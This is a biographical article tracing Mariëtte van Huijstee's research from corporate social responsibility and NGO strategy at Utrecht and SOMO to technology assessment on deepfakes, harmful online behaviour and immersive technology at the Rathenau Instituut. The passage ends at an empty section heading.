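# Mariëtte van Huijstee: a career from corporate accountability research to the Rathenau Instituut

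## Training and doctoral research at Utrecht University

Mariëtte van Huijstee is a Dutch social scientist who coordinates research on digitalisation at the Rathenau Instituut, an institute in The Hague that studies the effects of technology on society. She took her doctorate at Utrecht University with a thesis about companies and the organisations that campaign to change their behaviour. She then worked at SOMO (Stichting Onderzoek Multinationale Ondernemingen), an Amsterdam research organisation that investigates multinationals, and also taught at the Open University. She later moved into research on technology, but her subjects still overlap with that of her thesis, since they include the social responsibility of technology companies, according to her Rathenau Instituut staff page, *Dr. Mariëtte van Huijstee*.

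Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is a company's responsibility for the effects of its business on people and the environment. Some of those effects occur far from the company's own premises. A clothing brand may own no factories but buy from them, and a bank whose offices pollute very little may lend to mines and plantations. Much of the debate about CSR concerns how much responsibility companies have for such effects.

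A non-governmental organisation (NGO) is a private, non-profit organisation that pursues a public cause, such as environmental protection or human rights. Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) are examples. Trade unions are usually counted separately, and *Multi-stakeholder initiatives*, van Huijstee's guide for SOMO, uses the wider term civil society organisation (CSO) to cover both. An NGO cannot fine a company or pass a law against it, but it can embarrass or help the company. Van Huijstee's doctoral research is largely about what each of these two approaches achieves.

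Van Huijstee's training and doctoral research at Utrecht did not involve technology assessment, the Rathenau Instituut's line of work. Technology assessment is research on the social effects of technology that aims to inform parliament and public debate. For example, someone assessing virtual-reality headsets might ask what they record about their wearers and who may use the recordings.

### The doctorate

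According to the Rathenau Instituut, van Huijstee had "broad social science training" before earning a doctorate in CSR at Utrecht University's Copernicus Institute for Sustainable Development and Innovation. The articles she wrote there reflect the institute's environmental focus, as the NGOs in them are mostly environmental.

Van Huijstee completed her thesis, *Business and NGOs in interaction. A quest for corporate social responsibility*, in 2010. Pieter Glasbergen was her primary supervisor, and Pieter Leroy, from outside the university, was her second. Leroy also co-wrote an early literature review with her, and Glasbergen co-wrote most of what followed.

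Sources disagree on when van Huijstee received her doctorate. The Rathenau Instituut gives 2009, while Utrecht's research portal gives 16 April 2010, and the university's repository also lists her thesis, published by GeoMedia, under 2010. The April 2010 date is preferable because it is exact and comes from the university that conferred the degree. The 2009 date may be when she finished the manuscript, since Dutch candidates normally do so some months before they defend it, but this is a guess.

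### Partnerships and dialogue

The thesis title uses the neutral word "interaction", which covers both joint projects and boycotts. Scholars had tended to study either collaboration or confrontation. In a later paper, *Of Small Steps and Big Leaps* (2021), Nicholas Arnold, a researcher at the University of Basel's Center for Philanthropy Studies, distinguishes scholars who study collaboration between non-profits and business from those who draw on social movement studies and regard confrontation as indispensable. Van Huijstee started with collaboration and gradually moved towards confrontation.

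The research began with a survey of the academic literature on partnerships, a subject that had taken off in the mid-1990s. *Partnerships for sustainable development* (Van Huijstee, Francken and Leroy, 2007) defined a partnership as an arrangement in which partners from at least two of the spheres of state, market and civil society must work together, without a hierarchy, towards a sustainability goal. A ministry that hires a contractor to clean up a river does not meet this definition, because the ministry gives the orders.

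They found that researchers studied partnerships from two perspectives. Some took an institutional perspective and treated partnerships as a new arrangement in how societies govern the environment. These researchers might ask whether partnerships fill gaps that governments leave, or give governments an excuse to leave them. Others took the perspective of the individual actor, who uses a partnership as a tool. This second group might ask what WWF, for example, gets out of working with a timber company that it could not get some other way.

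The literature covered how partnerships function in depth but was much weaker on whether they do any good. Van Huijstee and colleagues concluded that partnerships and sustainable development were "more clearly linked discursively than empirically", meaning that people constantly spoke of the two together but few had shown that one led to the other. Although the field was more than ten years old, most of the work lacked the clear definition of success needed to judge whether a partnership had succeeded. They called for empirical research on the link, preferably combining the two perspectives.

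Her next study, with Glasbergen, examined stakeholder dialogue, a looser form of cooperation. In such a dialogue, a company meets people who have an interest in what it does, or who can affect it, without necessarily committing to a joint project. In *The practice of stakeholder dialogue between multinationals and NGOs*, Van Huijstee and Glasbergen (2008) looked for patterns in what drives these dialogues, which part of the company handles them, how topics and partners are chosen, what types of dialogue occur and what comes out of them.

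They then judged the answers by two standards. The first was a strategic management model, under which, roughly, a dialogue is worthwhile if it helps the company deal with groups that can help or harm its business. The second was a sustainability model, under which the dialogue ought to serve the environment. For example, a company that learns of a coming campaign against its packaging and changes the packaging meets both standards. If it instead uses the warning to prepare a better press release, it meets only the first.

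Strategic considerations appeared in every element of the practice, from the motives to the outcomes, while sustainability considerations were less prominent. Van Huijstee and Glasbergen concluded that dialogue with environmental NGOs has high instrumental value for a company's strategic management, and that it is "a possible but not a necessary instrument" for the company's environmental sustainability.

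This is not very attractive for an NGO, which gives up staff time, and perhaps some of its credibility, for meetings that reliably benefit the company but may not benefit the cause. The one consolation in the study was that individual participants seemed to learn from each other, and van Huijstee and Glasbergen suggested that this might be the added value of dialogue for sustainability. They were right to be tentative, because a manager who has learned a lot about deforestation may not be in a position to change what the company buys.

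### Two strategies, one company

If talking to companies has such uncertain results, an NGO might do better to confront them. A fair comparison would look at both approaches tried on the same company over the same issue, because otherwise the company or the issue could explain any difference in results. Van Huijstee and Glasbergen found such a case in the Netherlands.

It seems to have come out of work on banks. In June 2008 van Huijstee and Glasbergen presented *How bank-NGO interactions foster corporate social responsibility* in Boston, at an annual meeting of researchers on partnerships and alliances between organisations. The comparison appeared two years later in the journal *Business & Society*, with "sustainable banking" among its keywords, so the company was most likely a bank. Banks are an obvious target for this kind of pressure because campaigners who cannot influence the owner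 of a distant mine may still be able to influence its lender, which has high-street branches and customers who read newspapers.

Van Huijstee and Glasbergen (2010), in *NGO's Moving Business*, call the two strategies symbolic gain and symbolic damage. The terms come from a framework that the organisation scholars Frank den Hond and Frank de Bakker published in 2007, which Arnold explains clearly. NGOs can hurt or reward companies, and either effect can be material or symbolic. A boycott that cuts into sales does material damage, while a critical campaign does symbolic damage by attacking the company's reputation. An NGO that partners with a company or endorses its products can give it symbolic gain, because the association improves the company's image.

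Suppose that a bank lends to a firm that clears rainforest for plantations. An NGO that chooses symbolic damage publicizes the loans and shows the bank's customers photographs of the burnt land. An NGO that chooses symbolic gain offers to help the bank write a forest policy and publicly praises the bank when the policy comes out. Both NGOs want the bank to change, possibly in the same way.

According to den Hond and de Bakker, though, the strategies serve different purposes. Confrontational groups mostly try to discredit an existing practice, which they call de-institutionalisation. In the example, lending without any check on forests comes to be seen as embarrassing rather than normal. Collaborative groups concentrate on getting a preferred practice accepted in its place, such as a rule that the bank checks every plantation loan. This is called re-institutionalisation.

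The Dutch case supported this. According to Arnold's summary of the findings, the collaborative approach used symbolic gain mainly for re-institutionalisation, and succeeded. The confrontational approach used symbolic damage and succeeded in triggering de-institutionalisation, but failed when it was then also used to get an alternative adopted.

The failure suggests that an NGO cannot simply do both jobs in turn, probably because it lacks access. Arnold notes that companies are wary of organisations that attack them, and confrontational groups have little direct contact with the people who make the decisions. After showing that the old policy is indefensible, these groups are not involved in drafting the new one.

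This is still a single case, and other research that Arnold reviews suggests a less tidy division of labour. Pressure from campaigners has given companies a reason to set up CSR departments and has helped create private regulation schemes, so confrontation has contributed to new practices too. The safer conclusion is that campaigners who discredit a practice find it hard to determine what replaces it. A changed bank policy is also a real result, and easier to observe than a change in a forest, but the complaint in the 2007 review was that the literature had not linked the first kind of result to the second.

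Van Huijstee and Glasbergen also wanted to examine the interplay between the two strategies, and how an NGO's strategy relates to resource dependence, the extent to which a company and a stakeholder each need something that the other controls. A bank needs depositors' money but nothing so tangible from an environmental group, whose approval matters only as much as the bank's reputation requires. They describe the relation between dependence and strategy as dynamic, which seems plausible. A bank that has just had a month of bad press needs a respected NGO's approval much more than before, which would mean that the NGOs that attacked it had strengthened the bargaining position of those that collaborate with it.

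### What collaboration costs other campaigners

That reasoning suggests that the two kinds of NGO are natural allies. *Challenges for NGOs Partnering with Corporations* (2011), published the year after the doctorate, is less optimistic. It compares how WWF in the Netherlands and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American group, cope with corporate partners that operate by a different logic from their own. It concludes that an NGO's room for manoeuvre depends on the strategy towards companies that it has already chosen. Individual NGOs managed adequately within those limits, but the trend towards partnering created difficulties for NGOs as a field.

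Decisions that make sense for each organisation can therefore still leave the movement worse off. A company can point to its good relations with one NGO when another criticises it. Arnold, citing 2011 work by van Huijstee and colleagues, warns that as partnerships spread, the demands of more confrontational groups may be marginalised and those groups may have less space to operate.

Van Huijstee and Glasbergen were among the scholars who had asked for more research on how the two approaches interact, and Arnold tried to supply some in his paper. He reversed an older idea from the study of social movements, the "radical flank effect", which describes how radicals affect the prospects of moderates. Arnold asked managers of Swiss non-profits how collaborators affect the prospects of confronters. He started with the 117 organisations in an alliance behind the Corporate Responsibility Initiative,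 a Swiss campaign, and narrowed these to 23 that held a recognised certificate of sound reporting. Fourteen agreed to an interview, but too few of them were collaborators, so he approached several more organisations.

The interviews fit the Dutch case fairly well. Confrontational groups found collaborators helpful for re-institutionalisation, which symbolic damage had failed to achieve in the Netherlands. But they also found that collaborators made it harder to discredit existing practices, and therefore to replace them with anything more ambitious. They felt this most strongly when a formerly confrontational organisation started to work with companies. Arnold was recording managers' experiences, however, and campaigners are not neutral about a former ally that has just partnered with their target. He found no effect on money, where rivalry might have been expected to appear first.

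## Research on multinationals at SOMO, and teaching

After her doctorate, van Huijstee went to work for the kind of organisation she had been studying. In the preface to her 2012 guide, she writes that one of the main reasons she had left the university "a couple of years ago" was that she wanted to make CSOs more effective.

SOMO has researched multinationals since 1973, largely to give civil society organisations (CSOs) information they would struggle to collect themselves. For example, a union in a Bangladeshi garment factory may know who owns the factory, but not which European brands buy the clothes or who owns those brands. SOMO also trains CSOs and coordinates networks of them. *Farewell interview with Ronald Gijsbertsen*, by Skolnik and Hulshof, reports that SOMO grew from seven researchers to 44 employees under Gijsbertsen, its former managing director.

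Unlike a university, SOMO openly takes a side. It states on its *About us* page that its goal is a world in which public interests outweigh corporate interests, and it describes its research as "action-oriented", meaning that it investigates companies in order to restrain their power. Van Huijstee's subject barely changed when she moved there, but her research now had to help CSOs make decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation to a roundtable. At Utrecht she could stop at the conclusion that dialogue with NGOs was a possible but unnecessary instrument for a company's sustainability.

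The Rathenau Instituut gives no dates for her years at SOMO, so they have to be inferred mainly from her publications. Her remark in the preface dates the move to around 2010. SOMO was quoting her as one of its researchers by spring 2011, and her last known SOMO paper dates from April 2016. Van Huijstee and Wilde-Ramsing's *Remedy is the reason* (2020), a handbook chapter on complaint procedures, is weak evidence that she was still at SOMO, because academic handbooks take years to produce.

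### The guide to multi-stakeholder initiatives

Her main solo work at SOMO is *Multi-stakeholder initiatives. A strategic guide for civil society organizations*, published in March 2012. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Sigrid Rausing Fund paid for it, but SOMO took sole responsibility for the content.

In *How to best prepare for negotiations with the business world*, a SOMO interview from shortly before the guide's publication, Van Huijstee explained why CSOs needed it. CSOs often joined these initiatives without a strategy and had to make one up along the way. Usually only two or three people in a CSO had taken part in such an initiative, so few colleagues could learn from them. For the guide, she interviewed nine practitioners individually and others in three groups, and also drew on SOMO's own experience and the academic literature. Most of the experience came from Dutch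 and other Northern CSOs, which is a limitation because the people these initiatives are supposed to help mostly live in the South.

Van Huijstee defines multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) as processes in which companies and CSOs, sometimes with other interested parties, deal with each other to make business more sustainable. Her definition is deliberately broad. Some experts reserve the term for formal organisations that their stakeholders govern democratically, but many MSIs only become organisations after years of talking. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from well-managed forests, began convening in 1990 and took four years to agree on its principles and set up a secretariat. The narrow definition would leave out those four years, when the participants were deciding what "sustainable forestry" would mean and a CSO had the most to gain from good advice.

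MSIs exist because national governments cannot regulate international markets and CSOs lack the resources to put pressure on every irresponsible company. CSOs disagree about what MSIs are good for. Some want them to raise the minimum standard across a whole sector, even if that means settling for the lowest common denominator. Others think they are the only realistic way to change a sector. A more sceptical group sees them as one tool among many, alongside boycotts, lawsuits and lobbying. The most sceptical would use them only as a last resort, preferably after trying for enforceable regulation. Van Huijstee does not formally choose between these views, but her advice fits "one tool among many" best, because she tells CSOs to compare the costs, benefits and risks of joining an MSI with those of the alternatives.

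Taking part in a multi-stakeholder initiative (MSI) is considerable work for an NGO, whose staff have to prepare for meetings, comment on draft standards, report back to colleagues and learn enough about the market not to be intimidated by the company's experts. Because Northern organisers have few contacts in the South, Southern NGOs may face requests from several MSIs at once and can end up neglecting the work they were founded to do.

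A CSO also risks its reputation by joining an MSI, because it shares responsibility for what the MSI achieves. In 2011 a German television documentary accused WWF of legitimising destructive agriculture by taking part in soy and palm oil roundtables. WWF denied most of the accusations and argued that working with the few companies that dominate these markets protects biodiversity better than staying uninvolved. Either position could be right in a given case, but a CSO should know which one it holds before it faces public criticism.

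Van Huijstee puts most emphasis on having an exit strategy. Companies can treat membership of an MSI as insurance against bad publicity and change nothing, so a CSO should decide in advance what would count as failure and how it will respond. She admitted in the interview that this sounds obvious, but said that such strategies were "all too often" missing.

Some of her advice is tactical. A CSO's representative has to negotiate both with the companies and with colleagues and members at home. Van Huijstee points out that a representative can buy time by claiming to need to consult the people at home, even when that is not the real reason for the delay. This is a standard negotiating trick, though it would seem out of place in her academic papers. It also fits badly with the advice just before it in the guide, that CSOs should earn trust by being straight about what others can expect from them.

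### Soy, palm oil and the problem of who is inside

The guide's chapter on civil society builds on her doctoral comparison of confrontational and collaborative NGOs, which she now calls outsiders and insiders. She wants the two groups to plan together. She advises civil society organisations to find out what others are doing, including in the countries where the harm occurs, before they join a multi-stakeholder initiative. Once inside, she says, they should not try to keep outsiders quiet, because outsiders' campaigns are often why the companies agreed to take part.

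The Round Table on Responsible Soy, an MSI that certifies soy, shows how difficult this can be. It wanted the big producers and processors to join because they affected biodiversity the most. To get them, it allowed genetically modified soy under its certificate, a major sacrifice for the CSOs in the negotiations. Other CSOs then attacked the roundtable for this, and so in effect attacked the CSOs taking part in it.

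In the Netherlands, both camps belonged to the Dutch Soy Coalition. Its members disagreed about the roundtable but accepted that each had a role in reducing the harm from soy production. They could argue in private, which made it harder for companies to play them off against each other. Van Huijstee presents this as a model, and it is probably the best available arrangement. But it does not remove the disagreement, because an outsider who thinks the certificate makes bad soy respectable still has a reason to want the insiders to leave the roundtable.

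One organisation can also try to both work with companies and criticise them publicly. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, sits on the board of the Fair Wear Foundation, an MSI for clothing brands. When the campaign publicly criticised a company that belonged to one of the business associations on the board, some board members questioned whether the foundation was worth their while. The parties then agreed that the campaign would first let the association contact its member, and could go public if that failed. They continued to disagree about when the campaign could go public.

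The soy case also illustrates the hardest question in designing an MSI, which is how many companies to admit. Admitting more companies increases market coverage, but it also adds parties who can hold out for a weaker standard. Van Huijstee notes one possible solution: admit many companies but require them to keep improving. She also cites research on forest certification that found lenient schemes winning powerful members from stricter ones, so a demanding MSI may lose companies to a more lenient one.

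An MSI must also be able to punish its members, which is harder the bigger they are. In 2011 a Dutch documentary reported that IOI, a huge palm oil producer, owned a plantation on illegally claimed land in Sarawak, Malaysia, and was in conflict with the local community there. IOI belonged to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil and could still sell certified oil from its other plantations. The roundtable suspended certification of new IOI plantations but did not withdraw all of IOI's certification. If it had, IOI could probably have found less demanding customers, since Europe bought only 15% of the world's palm oil. The roundtable would then have lost much of its market coverage without helping the community.

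Van Huijstee also thinks an MSI should give workers and communities real representation and a way to complain. It should publish its procedures, and it should not depend entirely on corporate money, because it will then hesitate to expel the companies that fund it. She wants it to be evaluated independently, with a budget for this from the start.

The evidence in 2012 showed that MSIs were good at bringing parties together, but their effects on the people and places they were meant to help seemed marginal. Health and safety at work had improved somewhat, while the balance of power between buyers and suppliers, and between employers and workers, had hardly changed. She and her co-authors had found much the same gap in the partnership literature five years earlier. SOMO's *Annual Report* argues that the multinational itself needs radical change, whereas CSOs have mostly tried to make companies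 behave better.

### Human rights norms and how to use them

Most of her other SOMO publications concern two sets of international norms. The United Nations (UN) Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights date from 2011 and came out of six years of work by John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject. Under them, states must protect people against abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cover responsible business more widely. Their 2011 edition largely matches the Guiding Principles on human rights.

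Both expect companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for the harm they do or might do, acting on what they find and accounting for it. Neither can be enforced against a company as a law can. Van Huijstee complained about this before the UN had approved the Guiding Principles, in SOMO's *Behavioural guidelines for companies for approval to the UN Human Rights Council*. She also disliked a late addition that allowed companies to prioritise among the harms they had to address, since a company should not have so many violations that it needs to rank them. Her criticism is fair, but a retailer with thousands of suppliers has to choose which harms to address first. In the 2016 paper that she co-wrote, she accepts that severity affects what a company tackles first, but insists that the company remains responsible for the rest.

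The UN Guiding Principles were useful to campaigners because governments and many business associations had endorsed them. *How to use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Van Huijstee, Ricco and Ceresna-Chaturvedi, 2012) turned them into a method for checking companies. SOMO wrote the guide with the Argentine organisation CEDHA and the Indian organisation Cividep, again with money from the Dutch foreign ministry. The partners tested the method on one company case from Argentina and one from India.

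A CSO that knows of no abuse starts with a general check of the company's human rights policy, due diligence, arrangements for remedy and compliance with the law. If an abuse has happened, the CSO must work out how the company is involved. A company that causes the harm must stop and help to put it right. One that contributes to the harm must end its own contribution, press the others involved to stop, and help with remedy. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship must use its influence on whoever is causing it.

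If a supplier makes its workers do unpaid overtime to meet a buyer's deadlines, the buyer is contributing to the abuse, according to van Huijstee and colleagues, and should relax the deadlines, pay fair prices and arrange with the supplier to compensate the workers. The buyer would rather say that it is merely linked to the abuse, because then it would not owe a remedy. Even experts disagree about the boundary between contributing to an abuse and being linked to it, and the guide encourages CSOs to argue for a broad but well-founded reading of "contributing". This is sensible advice for an advocate, though a company's lawyers will argue for a narrow reading.

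Theuws, van Huijstee and colleagues' *Fatal Fashion* (2013), a SOMO report with the Clean Clothes Campaign, applied the norms to a much worse case. Fires at two garment factories, in Karachi and Dhaka, had killed more than 400 workers in late 2012. Inspections had failed at both, according to SOMO's *Companies' blind faith in failed auditing model*. The Karachi factory had received a certificate for good working conditions three weeks before the fire. In Dhaka, an inspection for the Business Social Compliance Initiative found safety violations, but the report went into a confidential database and nobody followed it up. In her 2012 guide, van Huijstee had named that initiative as one in which only industry representatives make the decisions.

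Victims of such abuses often cannot get redress in court and may have to rely on other complaint procedures, such as those of development banks or the National Contact Points that governments run under the OECD Guidelines. In *The Patchwork of Non-Judicial Grievance Mechanisms*, Genovese, Schuit and van Huijstee describe how much these procedures differ in the standards they apply, the companies they cover and the outcomes they can offer complainants. The procedures were meant to supplement the courts, but in many countries they are the only option. Van Huijstee was also the contact person for SOMO's training on these procedures, according to SOMO's *New brochure and training support human rights defenders*.

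Her last known SOMO paper, *Should I stay or should I go?* (2016), written with Wilde Ramsing and de Leeuw, is about when a company should end a relationship with a partner that violates human rights. This depends largely on leverage, the company's ability to change what its partner does. A company with leverage should use it, and one without should try to get some, for instance by joining forces with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, but first check whether its departure would also hurt people. For example, workers may lose their jobs if their factory loses its main customer.

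The OECD Guidelines describe leaving as a "last resort". The paper accepts this but argues that companies should raise the possibility much earlier, preferably in the contract, because a supplier has little reason to improve if it knows the buyer will stay regardless. A buyer that has tied itself to a supplier for years cannot credibly threaten to leave. Companies may also exaggerate how much they need a partner, and the paper questions whether any relationship is indispensable in the long run. The argument resembles van Huijstee's advice to CSOs in 2012. It also explains the palm oil roundtable's weakness, because IOI had good reason to doubt that it would ever be expelled.

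### The MVO Platform and the Open University

Van Huijstee also chaired the MVO Platform, according to the Rathenau Instituut, which does not give the years. MVO is the Dutch abbreviation for CSR, and the platform is a network of Dutch trade unions and NGOs that work on CSR, coordinated by SOMO. In the years before 2011, the platform and SOMO both sent Ruggie comments on drafts of the UN norms. SOMO pressed for companies to take responsibility for their whole supply chain and to be open about it. In a more recent submission on Dutch rules for sustainability reporting, the platform strongly supports more transparency and suggests ways to tighten the rules.

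In her 2012 guide, van Huijstee warned networks of civil society organisations (CSOs) to think carefully before joining a multi-stakeholder initiative (MSI), since their members may not agree on the conditions. But she thought such networks were very useful for coordinating CSOs inside an MSI with those outside it.

She also taught as a university lecturer at the Open University, where she was responsible for developing the course Corporate Responsibility for Sustainable Development. The Rathenau Instituut gives no dates for this either, so it is unclear whether she taught while working at SOMO. The Open University still lists the course, now with R. Beunen as instructor. It covers the responsibilities companies have to people and the environment besides making a profit, including how they should prevent or address pollution and human rights violations. The course takes 140 hours, and students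 pass by completing assignments at home and giving one presentation in an online class. Its textbook is a 2019 edition, so the current course may be rather different from the one she designed.

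## Joining the Rathenau Instituut and leading a research team

After SOMO, Van Huijstee joined the Rathenau Instituut, which also looks critically at companies, but for a different audience. SOMO did its research mainly for campaigners, while the Rathenau Instituut has to support debate in both houses of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). A group campaigning against a social media company, the company itself and the minister can all use the institute's work.

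The Dutch government founded the institute in 1986 as NOTA, an organisation for technology assessment. It took its present name in 1994 to honour Gerhart Rathenau, a researcher who had warned in the late 1970s how much computers would change people's lives, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2019-2020*. Rathenau had also advised the government to set up such an institute.

The institute is funded mostly with public money. In 2019, €4.5 million of its €5.3 million income came from the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2019* (2020). Most of the rest came from 28 outside projects, some for other ministries.

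The Rathenau Instituut depends on the government and also judges its policies, so it needs some protection. Under a decree in the Staatscourant (2009), the government gazette, the board must publish its work programme and submit it to the minister at the same time. The minister may comment, but the comments go to parliament with the programme, and the board must later report how it took them into account. These rules make it hard for a minister to quietly pressure the institute into dropping an awkward subject.

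This protects the research the institute chooses itself. In commissioned research, the client chooses the question, and van Huijstee's three main projects up to the end of 2024 all began with a request from a public body.

### When she arrived

The institute gives no date for her arrival. Its annual reports list each publication's authors, and she is not among them in 2019 or 2020. This is weak evidence that she had not yet joined, because a new researcher can easily work for a year before publishing, and the institute hired 19 people in 2019 alone. The earliest dated record of her is a talk on 3 June 2021 at an innovation festival held by NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, listed in the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* (2022).

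She therefore joined between April 2016, the date of her last known SOMO paper, and June 2021, much more likely towards the end of that period. Two large reports with her as first author came out in the summer of 2021, and each must have taken months, so the best guess is that she started in 2020 or very early in 2021.

She was a coordinator by 2022, but it is also unclear whether she joined as one or became one later. In its annual report for 2021, the institute calls her "theme coordinator" under a quotation from the newspaper NRC of 26 July 2021, but it compiled that report in 2022 and may have used the title she held by then.

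The order of authors weakly suggests that Van Huijstee began as a researcher. Linda Kool and Petra Verhoef, both theme coordinators in 2021, were mostly listed last or near the end in 2020. Van Huijstee was listed first on both of her 2021 reports and last on one from 2023. But Kool was also listed first on a 2019 publication, so the pattern is not reliable enough to date a promotion.

It was a difficult year to be new at the institute. Most of the staff were working from home because of the pandemic, and the director, Melanie Peters, died in August. An interim director took over on 11 October, four days before van Huijstee presented her first big study to members of the European Parliament.

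### From supply chains to platforms

Van Huijstee knew a lot about what society can expect of companies, though she had no obvious background in digital technology. The European Science-Media Hub's *Mariëtte van Huijstee*, a biography on a European Parliament site for journalists and scientists, describes her as an expert on the international norms for responsible business conduct. She had worked with these UN and OECD norms at SOMO. She now applied this expertise to social media and other platform companies, and to how digitalisation shifts power between companies and the people who deal with them.

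Both fields involve arguments about how far a company contributed to harm that someone else did directly. When a supplier locks the fire exits in its factory, the clothing brand it supplies may have contributed by setting impossible deadlines. When social media users send each other threats, the company may have contributed by designing a feed that shows the angriest messages to the most people.

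Due diligence also came up in the institute's work in 2021, when her colleague Pieter van Boheemen presented a "due diligence cycle" for disinformation to the Benelux Parliament. In this cycle, a platform identifies disinformation and prevents its spread under a regulator's supervision. It is unknown whether he took the idea from van Huijstee. The Rathenau Instituut told the Dutch House of Representatives that the proposed Digital Services Act, a European law on online platforms, could be stricter in requiring platforms to identify their own risks. A European law would be enforceable, unlike the UN norms.

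### Deepfakes

At the NPO festival in June 2021, van Huijstee spoke to journalists and programme makers about images, sound and text made with AI. Such technology could correct a slip of the tongue in a recording, but it could also leave people unsure what was real and make them trust the news less.

The following month, Van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) published a much longer study of the problem, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*. They considered what the European Union should do about deepfakes, which are video, images or sound faked with AI. STOA, the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, commissioned the study. Van Huijstee was the first named of seven authors from four institutes in the Netherlands, Germany and the Czech Republic.

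STOA had asked them to examine the technical, social and legal background and then develop and assess policy options, according to *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing on the study. They had to pay particular attention to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, both still proposals at the time.

They grouped the harms by who suffers them. A deepfake can cause a person psychological damage or ruin their reputation. It can also be used to blackmail a family or company, or to weaken trust in a political party. Across society, deepfakes may lead to more gender inequality and widespread mistrust. Most deepfakes at the time were malicious, including pornography made without the consent of the person shown, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021).

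The policy options covered five dimensions: technology, creation, circulation, target and audience. Suppose a man makes a fake pornographic video of his former partner and posts it online. A law could restrict the software he used, punish him for making the video, or require the platform to remove it. The government could also help the woman get redress and teach viewers to doubt what they see.

The main conclusion was that regulation should not concentrate on the technology alone, and that limiting the risks would probably take a combination of measures. The example supports this, because a compulsory label saying the video is fake may stop viewers from believing it, but the woman's colleagues have still watched it. Labels work much better against a faked speech by a politician, where the harm depends on people believing it.

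Van Huijstee presented the findings online on 15 October 2021. In an interview with the Science-Media Hub, she said she feared deepfakes would play a decisive role in future fake news. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and, in 2024, the AI Act, which includes a duty to disclose deepfakes. It is hard to tell how much the study influenced these laws, since many others were also advising the legislators.

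### Harmful behaviour online

Her other report from that summer was for the WODC, the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. The WODC wanted to know what harmful and immoral behaviour occurs online, how common it is and what the government could do about it. *Online ontspoord* (roughly, "Derailed online"; Van Huijstee, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2021) presented a taxonomy, the first overview of such behaviour in the Netherlands. Van Huijstee was again the first author, this time of five. An English edition, *Harmful Behaviour Online*, followed in 2022.

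The taxonomy contains at least 22 forms of behaviour, among them hate speech, phishing, pornography addiction and extreme challenges. Phishing is a crime against someone else, pornography addiction mostly harms the addict, and spreading a conspiracy theory may be legal. Van Huijstee and colleagues put these very different problems in one scheme because they wanted ministries, companies and civil society to coordinate their response.

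A wide scheme has a political drawback, though. Kajsa Ollongren, then interior minister, cited the study when answering a member of parliament who suspected the big platforms of politically motivated censorship. She used it to point out that regulation mainly covered illegal content and not other undesirable content. Government interest in legal but undesirable messages does not reassure someone worried about censorship. Van Huijstee and colleagues acknowledged that moral norms change, and called for a public debate about what people should be allowed to do online.

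The various forms of behaviour have some causes in common. The study started from *Evil Online*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeroen van den Hoven, who see the internet as an environment with its own moral hazards. *Harmful Behaviour Online*, a Rathenau Instituut web page on the study, says that someone who would never insult a passer-by may easily insult someone on Twitter. Van Huijstee told NRC that social media are "dehumanised", because users see each other's names and avatars but not the people their messages affect.

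Some of the causes of harmful behaviour online lie in the design of the services. In February 2022, the institute told the House of Representatives' digital affairs committee that mechanisms on the internet and social media can inspire, facilitate and amplify such behaviour (*Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake de rol van social mediaplatformen*, 2022). This was probably the finding with the largest consequences for companies, because a platform whose design makes users behave worse can be asked to change that design, not just to deal with the harm afterwards.

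It was harder to establish how common the behaviour was. Doxing, for example, which means publishing someone's private details to intimidate them, had become more visible since the start of the pandemic, but without figures the researchers could not conclude that it had increased. The institute argued for a national reporting centre, partly to get a better idea of the numbers. A taxonomy is a useful start for that because it defines what to count, but it cannot show which of the 22 problems deserves the most money.

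### Immersive technology

Immersive technology includes virtual reality (VR), which surrounds users with a digital world, usually through a headset, and augmented reality (AR), which adds a digital layer to the physical world. A mechanic wearing AR glasses, for example, can see instructions projected over an engine. Other researchers at the institute had published on VR in 2019 and on AR and speech technology in 2020, so van Huijstee's team was continuing an existing line of work.

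It did so at a time of great excitement about the "metaverse", a virtual world in which people would supposedly work, shop and meet. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in late 2021. In March 2023 the institute launched the podcast *Immersed in a new reality*, in which van Huijstee's colleagues Stefan Roolvink and Wouter Nieuwenhuizen asked whether people would soon live in such a world. One episode was about young artists and another about healthcare. In an article accompanying the podcast, the institute doubted the more enthusiastic descriptions of the metaverse because existing digital infrastructure could not support such a world.

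The team's main publication on the subject, *Immersive Technologies* (Ex, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2023), appeared that autumn. Written for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, it reviewed the uses and risks of VR and AR. Van Huijstee was the last of the five authors. The short study drew on the institute's existing knowledge, a literature review, working sessions and interviews with experts. The researchers judged the risks by their effect on public values such as privacy and democracy, compared them with existing policy and listed options for action.

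The researchers were most concerned about data. Immersive devices can record their users' voices, irises, pupil reflexes and nervous system signals. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the researchers concluded that further development of the technology would increase the risk of manipulation, and that existing laws and policies could not contain the threat from large-scale data collection by big technology companies. Companies and governments could collect such data once the user consented, but consent offers little protection because few people know what their pupils reveal.

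Van Huijstee explained the mechanism in March 2024 at CWI, a research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. Her slides, *Immersive technologies through the lens of public values* (2024), describe a "cybernetic feedback loop" in which a company collects data on a user's body and behaviour, analyses them and applies the results. In a virtual shop, for instance, a headset might register that a customer keeps looking at a pair of shoes. The software infers that she is tempted and has a friendly assistant offer her a discount. Her reaction provides new data that can help the software aim its next attempt better.

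The slides call these analyses and applications "possible", an important qualification. Technology assessment tries to identify problems while there is still time to influence a technology, so it often has to consider what a device could do. As a result, some of the problems it identifies never occur. The metaverse already looked less imminent by the time of the talk.

### What a coordinator does

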